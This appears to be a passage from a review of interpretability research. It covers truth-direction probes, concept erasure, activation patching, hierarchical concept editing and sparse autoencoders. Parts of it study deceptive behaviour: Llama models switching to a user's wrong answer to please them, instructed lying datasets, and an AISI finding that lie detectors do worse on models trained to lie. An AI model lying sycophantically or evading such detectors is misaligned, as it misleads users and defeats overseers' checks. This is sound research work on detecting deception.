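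At layer 7, p accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 g accounted for more than p. In the formula, |g|² − |p|² therefore goes from negative through zero to positive. The negation objection can be right about one layer of a model and wrong about another, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

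Even in a good layer, a truth direction may not carry over to a different task or prompt. Some of Poulis and colleagues' statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

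### Five types of truth and two of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across a wider range of material. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. For most types, they made statements false in different ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or using a wrong name, so that no single cue identified the false ones.

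They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. They counted the reply as a lie when the model switched from its first answer to the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. The honest counterpart had the same biography and question, but the user's answer matched the model's first one. The expectation-inverted dataset used the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" at the start. Because a false statement follows this instruction, they labelled false statements honest and true statements lies.

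Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of material it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

The failure on sycophancy was milder in base models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the factual types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying before post-training and 0.62 after. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods inside the model, and that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic. The suggested link to behaviour is a guess, since they did not show that the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour. In the Qwen models, the shift appeared only with a more strongly constrained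 probe.

The 0.55 does not rule out a general truth direction in the model, for the reason the negation example shows. A probe trained in one domain learns the sum of whatever directions predict truth there, and a strong domain-specific part can ruin its performance elsewhere even if both domains share a general part. Training on both domains can recover the general part.

The combined probe's success is also weaker evidence for a general representation of truth than it seems. Suppose truth changes only the first entry of the activation for factual statements and only the second for sycophantic replies. The direction (1, 1) would then separate true from false in both domains because it adds the two unrelated signals, even though the model has no general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

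### Comparing two probes

The usual way to compare directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. By this measure most of the probes were nearly unrelated, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights a and b, and with Σ standing for the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how they vary together, it is

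cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores. It therefore compares the probes' outputs rather than their weights, which ordinary cosine compares.

The two cosines differ greatly when activations hardly vary in most directions. Suppose the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, because the second entry is almost constant and the weights on it rarely matter. Llama's activations have 8,192 entries, but nearly all the variation in these datasets lies in fewer than 100 directions.

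Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is less surprising given that the second probe in each pair was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well. The Mahalanobis cosine also cannot predict transfer to a new domain without labels from that domain, because it requires a probe trained there. It is mainly useful as a warning that an ordinary cosine near zero does not show that two probes measure different things.

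### Erasing directions

If a model has several truth directions, some more general than others, removing some of them should expose the others. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this one direction at a time. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, and trains a new probe on what remains. Repeating this gives perpendicular directions, each carrying some information about the label that the earlier ones missed.

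Ying and colleagues ran INLP in two stages. They first trained each probe on all domains together, which gave general directions. The first of these was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. They then removed the general directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and ran INLP on each domain separately. Most of the directions from this second stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. An ordinary probe trained on one domain would not have revealed these directions, because it mixes them with the general ones.

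The other method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removes all the information about a label that a linear probe could use, in a single step. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes their component along the line between the average true activation and the average false one, and reverses the rescaling. The two averages are then the same, so a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. The rescaling keeps the overall change to the activations as small as possible.

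Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time and then retrained the probes. Accuracy on the erased type fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other domains were still perfect on their own material but now transferred to only some of the other domains. This suggests that most truth-related directions are shared by several domains but not all. A model fitted to these results put most of the weight on directions shared by three to six domains.

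For steering, they switched to Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average (about 5% in the odds), while the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7%). The sycophancy direction lowered the odds more than the general one did, so the general direction may have failed because it mixes sycophancy with facts, and the test contained only facts. The directions could rank differently on a test of sycophancy.

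These effects are far smaller than those Marks and Tegmark found, but the tasks differ. Marks and Tegmark steered a model that was about to label a statement TRUE or FALSE, whereas here the model had to prefer one answer to another. A direction may strongly affect how a model judges statements but barely affect how it answers questions.

### True, believed or expected

A truth probe could track whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, or whether the context calls for that statement. The cases below distinguish these possibilities.

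| Statement and context | True? | Taken to be true by the model? | Called for by the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", with no special context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A popular misconception that the model has absorbed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong answer repeated to please an expert user | No | No | Yes |
| "Paris is in France", after an instruction to be dishonest | Yes | Yes | No |

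Simple factual statements all match the first row or its exact opposite, so a probe trained on them could be tracking any of the three. The two datasets of lies are more informative. A probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0 on the expectation-inverted dataset, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for what the context calls for should have one near 1. The actual AUROC was 0.55, which fits neither. Probes trained on that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so they had apparently learned, in part, to recognize literal falsehood.

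The combined probe may track whether a reply is as honest as the user expects, which would fit all the labels, or it may add up several unrelated signals. It can't be tracking literal truth, because it has to classify "Paris is in France" as honest in a plain context and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. It can't be tracking only what the context calls for either, because sycophantic replies and their honest counterparts both agree with the user. Directions for factuality can reverse during role-play, which also suggests that context strongly influences them.

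Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason to expect this. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with true ones and false statements with false ones, so judging whether earlier statements are true helps predict later ones. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. A representation that forms this way is useful for predicting what kind of text comes next, so one would expect it to depend on context.

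Testing whether a probe tracks belief requires a separate measure of what the model believes. Ying and colleagues used the answer the model gave before it saw the biography. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts them well enough that "belief" is a useful description. If a probe agreed with this measure even where the model is mistaken, that would be good evidence that the probe tracks belief. Accuracy alone isn't, because a probe's accuracy goes up when it is right where the model is wrong.

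The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a harder test, using 13 models that developers had trained to lie and whose hidden beliefs could be verified in their written reasoning. Activation-based detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but they did much worse on the models trained to lie. Their success on prompted lies may therefore depend partly on the prompt.

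### Whether activations hold more than the output

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue that models represent correct answers better than they express them. Using 50 questions, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's mean representation of wrong answers from its mean representation of right ones. For each new question, they chose the answer furthest along this direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.7% to 80.4%.

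The lower figure comes from taking the answer whose words the model gives the highest probability, not from asking the model the question, so an oddly phrased correct answer can lose to a fluent wrong one. A fairer comparison would show the model all the options and have it choose. The result also needs a baseline that uses only the wording of the answers, since 50 labelled questions may be enough to learn how a benchmark phrases its correct answers. In a more realistic test, a small model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and the direction was used to pick one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% for the model's default answer, although a perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. This result is weak evidence that the model has hidden knowledge a probe could use.

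Armstrong and colleagues also found that the directions for different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular, and concluded that models have separate notions of correctness. However, they measured this with the ordinary cosine, which can be low even when a direction transfers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between the directions from science and biology questions was below 0.16, yet the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. The evidence for separate notions is stronger where transfer was weak. On TruthfulQA, the science direction gained only 5 points, compared with 42 for the direction from TruthfulQA itself.

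### Directions that survive a change of dataset

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, compared ways of extracting a direction when the training data contain a misleading cue. They tested grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity, but not truth. For harmful requests, the cue was whether a prompt was direct or disguised, for example as role-play. The cue matched the label 95% of the time in training, and 95%, 50% or 5% of the time in testing, depending on the test set.

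The CARE method gives each style its own direction, made up of a part that all styles share and a remainder perpendicular to it. It learns both parts together, so differences between styles can go into the remainders. The table shows accuracy on the three test sets, with CARE using only the shared part. Invariant risk minimization is an older method for finding one direction that works equally well in every style.

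| Method | Grammatical number, GPT-2 | Harmful requests, Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93% / 50% / 6% | 95% / 69% / 44% |
| Logistic regression | 93% / 57% / 19% | 95% / 71% / 47% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 93% / 57% / 21% | 94% / 71% / 48% |
| CARE, shared part | 99% / 91% / 85% | 91% / 87% / 82% |

With the cue reversed, difference of means classified grammatical number correctly only 6% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing but the cue. Even so, it steered GPT-2 towards the other verb form better than CARE in that test. CARE steered best in 19 of the 30 comparisons, and difference of means in the other 11. CARE was not always reliable, since its shared part fell to 45% on harmful requests in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

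For truth, the groups could be affirmative and negated sentences, or conversations with and without a stated user opinion. But CARE would need a label for every training example, and for the lower rows of the table of cases, the right label depends on whether the researcher is looking for truth, belief or what the context calls for.

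## Nested categories: testing by intervention whether a concept is used

A direction can classify a concept badly and still steer a model well, as difference of means did for grammatical number in GPT-2. The reverse also happens, so researchers need separate tests of whether a model uses a concept. Nested categories suit such tests because they allow precise predictions. For example, Tokyo is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. If an edit makes a model treat Tokyo as a city in France, the model should also place Tokyo in Western Europe and Europe.

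Sakata and colleagues tested four models on five such hierarchies: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They kept only the relations that the model already got right in a multiple-choice test.

### A direction for every category

To fit the directions for Llama 3.1 8B, they first recorded the activation for an item such as "Tokyo" at layer 12 and the average activation for its parent, "Japan", at layer 21. They then calculated how a small change in the first activation would change the second, and averaged the result over eight examples. This gives a matrix W and an offset b such that

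activation for parent ≈ W · (activation for item) + b.

Inverting this map turns the activation for "Japan" into a direction that marks items belonging to Japan. An exact inverse would magnify noise, so the inverse uses only the 160 strongest components of W. There are 12 maps, one for each level of each hierarchy, and each category on a level has its own direction.

To classify an item, they chose the category whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, although the direction for Japan still required examples of places in Japan. Accuracy averaged 75% over the five hierarchies, compared with 55% for an ordinary linear classifier and 40% for directions made by averaging the activations of each category's members.

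As a control, they shuffled the parents in the test data, and accuracy fell to 0.7%. But the shuffle gave every item a wrong parent, so any accurate method would have scored close to zero. A predictor given only the spelling of the names, like the one Garg used for places, would be a more useful control.

### Where the edit has to happen

To move an item from one category to another, Sakata and colleagues changed its activation h at every layer to

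h′ = h + β|h|(v_new − v_old),

where |h| is the length of the activation, the two v's are unit directions and β is 0.085. If the directions are perpendicular, the edit at each layer is about 12% as long as the activation. It succeeds when the model gives the new category a higher probability than the old one, which happened in 56% of cases.

This test is fairly easy to pass, since the new category only has to rank above the old one. In a related test, the new category became the model's first choice among all the options in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. The edits also had side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied them to items from a third category, the model got 21% of its previously correct answers wrong. The success rate also depends on the prompt format. The 56% comes from multiple-choice questions, while the average with short sentences such as "Tokyo is part of" is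 80%. The simple averaged directions also work much better with sentences, succeeding in 55% of cases instead of 16%.

Success depends even more on which layers the edit covers.

| Layers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

The edit changes only the activation at the item's own token, while the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt. Attention has to carry the information from "Tokyo" to later tokens, and most of this transfer apparently happens in the first dozen layers, so changing the activation at "Tokyo" after that is too late to affect the answer. It is less likely that the directions simply fit the other layers poorly, because they come from layer 12 and still work in layers 1 to 10.

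The later layers may well use a copy of the category at another token. Replacing the activation at the last token in those layers would test this. At the item's token, though, the probe's success clearly doesn't show that the model uses the category, because the probe can read it from layer 12, where an edit has almost no effect unless it starts in an earlier layer.

### Changing the country and checking the continent

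In a further experiment, Sakata and colleagues edited only a place's country and then asked the model separately about its country, region and continent. For example, after they changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa above Asia as its continent.

The overall numbers don't fit the explanation this seems to support, that the model works out the continent from the country. When the new country was on another continent, Llama 3.1 8B switched to the new country in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. So in at least 33% of cases, it switched to the new continent but not to the new country. The direction for France probably includes a general European component that affects the continent directly. Sakata and colleagues say that their results do not establish that changes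 propagate step by step through the hierarchy.

When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the model kept the right region and continent in 85% of cases. An edit that does nothing also preserves both, which weakens this evidence. Across the five hierarchies, 86% of the failed changes left the model's first choice unchanged.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Another way to test whether a model uses a concept is to remove information instead of replacing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, an early language model from Google that predicts words from the text on both sides. They first checked that a linear probe could read a property, such as part of speech. They then removed the property with iterative nullspace projection, stopping when no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common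 label, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

One control removes the same number of random directions. A second control provides the correct labels as an extra input and retrains the final step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the procedure also removed something else.

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

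| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, random directions | Words correct, property's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 90% | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The last row is the best example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to need. Part of speech clearly matters, since removing the 12 types lowers the score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about 4. The evidence is thin for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are also important. Their test removes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly everything, and removing as many random directions does almost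 as much harm.

These results are for words that BERT can see. When the word is hidden, as in BERT's training, removing grammatical relations does exactly as much damage as removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries now lowers accuracy by about a point, compared with less than half a point for random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly after all. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes replacing the iterative procedure with methods that remove a property more precisely, which should do less damage to other information.

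### Patching one prompt into another

Amnesic probing tests whether a model needs some information. Activation patching, as Barez and colleagues point out, tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer, then runs the second prompt with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling the location.

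Patching a single direction is more precise. If a is the activation in the Eiffel Tower run, b the activation in the Colosseum run and v a unit direction, the patched activation is

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v.

Suppose a is (3, 1), b is (−2, 4) and v is (1, 0). The projections onto v are 3 and −2, so b′ is (−2, 4) + 5 × (1, 0) = (3, 4). The first entry now comes from the Eiffel Tower run, and the second is unchanged. If the answer changes to "Paris", the first entry seems to represent the city.

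An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Suppose a researcher thinks the model first looks up a landmark's city and then answers a question about that city. The second prompt could be "People near the Colosseum speak", which the model completes with "Italian". If the researcher copies in the city from the Eiffel Tower prompt, the hypothesis predicts "French", which the model wouldn't answer to either prompt alone. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how closely the model's outputs match such predictions. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the hypothesized algorithm and in the model. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of these interventions.

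The researcher still has to find where the model represents the city, which distributed alignment search does automatically. It rotates the space of activations, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and adjusts the rotation so that the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

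*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect matches for whether two things are equal and whether one word's meaning entails another's. But the representation of entailment turned out to split into representations of the individual words, while the representation of equality did not. A perfect match therefore doesn't guarantee that the model represents the variable as a single unit.

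### An edit that works by the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Patching a direction can produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose an MLP layer's activation is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum, and only the second entry affects the rest of the model. A positive value there favours "Paris" and a negative one "Rome". The first entry distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, and the second is 0 for both, so the layer plays no part in the choice.

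The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) combines the two entries. The two prompts' activations have projections of 0.71 and −0.71 onto v, so patching adds 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the Colosseum activation. This gives (0, 1), and the second entry now favours "Paris". The difference between the prompts came from the first entry and the effect on the answer came from the second, although the model never connects the two. A search that rewards directions only for changing the output can easily find such a combination.

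Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Distributed alignment search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because many directions inside an MLP have no effect on its output. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

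Some of the developers of distributed alignment search disagreed. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The numerical example shows why the definition is open to dispute. The Colosseum activation, (−1, 0), is the sum of (−0.5, −0.5), which lies along v, and (−0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to it. Their effects on the second entry cancel. One can describe the layer either as not conveying the city or as conveying it twice, with opposite effects. Makelov and colleagues accept that the second description is possible in principle but find it implausible, because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange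 the information.

The dispute suggests some practical checks, whichever description is better. One is to patch the whole layer. In the example, this leaves the second entry at 0 and changes nothing, which suggests that the single direction may be misleading. Another is to remove the part of v that the rest of the model ignores. This leaves (0, 1), and patching along that direction has no effect because both activations are at 0 on it. A direction that the model normally uses should still have an effect after this removal. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for name position that passed further tests of its role in the model, and they argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

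Comparing the patched activation with normal ones also helps. In the example, (0, 1) is perpendicular to both originals, so the model may never produce anything like it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) covers this problem more generally. Sakata and colleagues edited the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely, but the 21% rate of side effects suggests that their edits changed more than the category.

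### Readable early in training, but with little effect

Sakata and colleagues' other models also show that a category can be readable but have little influence. In Qwen3 14B, their directions classified organisms with 80% accuracy but changed the model's answer in only 12% of cases. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied how this gap develops during training in six sizes of Pythia, a model family with public checkpoints from different stages of training. At every size, a probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 of 143,000 onwards.

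Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared its effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the probe's direction did no better or worse than the random ones. It made the right answer significantly less likely in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 training steps. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000.

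Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. But in these results they never become causal in any lasting way, so the size of the lag is unknown. Two of the 48 results would be significant by chance, which makes the five exceptions hard to interpret. In the two largest models, the noise is greater than the largest effect found in any model. A smaller study of another model family, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

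The high probe scores also need to be compared with a baseline from the text alone, which Xun does not report. A probe that is nearly perfect after less than 1% of training may only be detecting the wording of the prompt. The choice of direction may matter too. Xun used logistic regression, which steered truth judgments much less effectively than difference of means in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

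### Separate circuits for a concept and for the next word

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce a probe's score. They used concept-targeted attribution, which traces the probe's score back through the model to the features that raised it, as existing methods do for the score of the next token. To make this possible, they replaced the MLPs with transcoders, networks that reproduce an MLP's output from a small number of active features.

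For each prompt, they drew one graph of the features that contributed to the probe's score and another of those that contributed to the next token. They then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B over 50 prompts per concept, followed by the share of those prompts whose next token changed.

| Concept | Before | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
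|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 / 0% | 101.8 / 100% | 36.5 / 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 / 0% | 28.7 / 100% | 0.6 / 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 / 0% | −20.9 / 92% | −11.2 / 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 / 25% | 41.8 / 100% | 2.9 / 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate circuits to encode a concept and to generate text. This separation partly results from how they chose the features. Probe-only features are the ones missing from the next-token graph, so removing them should leave the next token unchanged. For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features also changed the probe score more than removing the probe-only features did. Much of what the probe detects therefore affects the next token, most clearly for truthfulness.

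The next token may also have little to do with the concept, and a representation that doesn't affect that token could still matter later in the response. Toxicity may not be a very abstract concept, since most of the probe's signal comes from two first-layer features that respond to expletives, slurs and insults about intelligence.

### Are abstract concepts harder to move?

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared concrete and abstract concepts in six models that take both images and text. They computed each concept's direction as the difference between the mean activations for images with and without the concept. They then added the direction to one layer at a time while the model described another image, and GPT-4o judged whether the concept appeared in the description.

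The table shows the success rate at the best layer, averaged over the models. The spread index is 0 if only one layer has an effect and approaches 1 if all layers have the same effect.

| Concept | Best success rate | Spread across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, such as a cat | 0.587 | 0.071 |
| Visual styles, such as a cartoon | 0.257 | 0.338 |
| Emotions, such as disgust | 0.754 | 0.341 |
| Abstract concepts, such as justice | 0.253 | 0.429 |

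Deng and colleagues conclude that models store objects in a few layers and spread abstract concepts across many. The difference in spread is large only when they measure it by success rate. Their index of spread is almost the same for objects and abstract concepts on the other two measures, the similarity of the description to the concept (0.024 against 0.038) and the increase in the concept word's score (0.932 against 0.942).

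The low success rate may also have causes other than abstractness. Visual styles were just as hard to steer, and emotions, which have no fixed appearance either, were the easiest. The image pairs also differed in quality. For objects, each pair showed the same picture before and after the object was removed. For abstract concepts, Deng and colleagues contrasted different photographs of opposites, such as peace and war, which also differ in setting, colour and content. The resulting directions probably contain more irrelevant information, which alone could make them worse at steering.

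## Sparse features and single neurons: which unit carries a concept

In the experiments on truth and nested categories, researchers chose and labelled the concepts in advance. To find a model's concepts without choosing them first, researchers need units they can inspect one at a time. The obvious candidates are the model's neurons.

Neurons are the inner parts of an MLP, and Llama-3-8B has 14,336 of them in each layer. In this and most other recent models, a neuron has three fixed lists of weights, g, u and w, each as long as the activation h. It computes one number,

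a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

and adds a·w to the residual stream. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The neuron fires when a is well above or well below zero. Which texts make it fire depends on g and u, but what it adds is always a multiple of the same vector, w. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

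### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on seemingly unrelated inputs. One in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

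The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts: a lawyer speaking, along (1, 0); legal vocabulary, along (0, 1); and cooking, along (−0.6, −0.8). A text about cooking gives the neurons the values −0.6 and −0.8. The projections of these values onto the three directions are −0.6, −0.8 and 1, so later layers that ignore negative projections detect only cooking.

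This fails when concepts occur together. A lawyer (strength 3) speaking about cooking (strength 2) produces 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (1.8, −1.6). The projections are 1.8 for the lawyer and 0.2 for cooking, instead of 3 and 2. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent from most texts, which is usually the case.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, but that does not prove superposition. Two concepts along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do not interfere, because the directions are perpendicular, yet the first neuron responds to both. Superposition nevertheless became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. If it is right, researchers learn little from examining neurons one by one and have to recover the overlapping directions first.

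### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For an activation h and a dictionary of n features, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ) for each feature i,

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The weights eᵢ and bᵢ determine how strongly feature i is active, dᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and c is an offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average of

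L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes active features so that the autoencoder uses only a few at a time.

In this example, the dictionary consists of the three directions above, the eᵢ are the same lists, and the offsets are 0. The activation (3, 2) has projections of 3, 2 and −3.4, so the features have strengths 3, 2 and 0. The rebuilt activation matches the original exactly, since 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Lowering both strengths by 0.05 makes the copy inexact but reduces the loss to 0.495. Autoencoders of this kind therefore tend to underestimate how strongly features are present.

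The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to merge a role with its usual vocabulary, which is a worse side effect for anyone studying roles. For example, a dictionary could contain a single feature for a lawyer using legal vocabulary, along (0.83, 0.55). This feature alone rebuilds (3, 2) at a strength of about 3.6, for a loss of only 0.36. If lawyers and legal vocabulary usually occur together in the training text, the penalty favours merging them, even if the model represents them separately. Later autoencoders often cap the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength, but a cap also favours merging.

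### One abstract feature: errors in code

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and obtained thousands of features. A human rater scored how interpretable the neurons and features were, from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. One of the more abstract features responded to errors in code. It first stood out because it was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python function.

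A feature for spelling mistakes would have done the same, so Templeton and colleagues put similar typos into ordinary English, where the feature stayed inactive. It was active on the equivalent mistake in two other programming languages, and on errors with no misspelling, such as dividing by zero. When they artificially raised the feature's activation on correct code, Claude predicted an error message for a nonexistent error. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. In one case Claude rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on details of the prompt.

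This is good evidence that the feature reflects more than wording, and that the model uses it. But the examples were selected, so they do not show how many bugs the feature misses or how often it is active on correct code. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the code feature but warns against naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly. The best-known feature in the study, for the Golden Gate Bridge, is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

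### Comparisons with simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025, tested sparse autoencoders on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of the autoencoders' features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. As detectors, these features had an average AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.94 for difference of means. In steering, on a scale from 0 to 2, the features scored about 0.17, difference of means scored 0.24, and prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.89.

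When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, its detection score rose to about 0.92. The dictionary therefore often contained a suitable feature, and much of the failure was due to wrong labels. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.91, almost as high. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated verses about interpretability research, links the AxBench result to a broader complaint that advanced methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

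Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets and also found no consistent advantage from using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations, even with little data or noisy labels. When a Google DeepMind team used probes to detect harmful requests, a probe on raw activations was almost perfect on unfamiliar types of prompt, while probes on sparse autoencoder features were clearly worse. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

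Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied later in 2025 that these tests measure the wrong thing. A probe needs labels, so nobody can train one for a concept they have not thought of. They see autoencoders as useful for drawing attention to unknown concepts, which researchers can then study with other tools. The code feature fits this view fairly well. AxBench doesn't contradict the reply, since all its concepts were known in advance. But the reply leaves no baseline for judging autoencoders, unless someone compares them with another way of discovering concepts, such as asking a language model to read the texts and suggest what they have in common.

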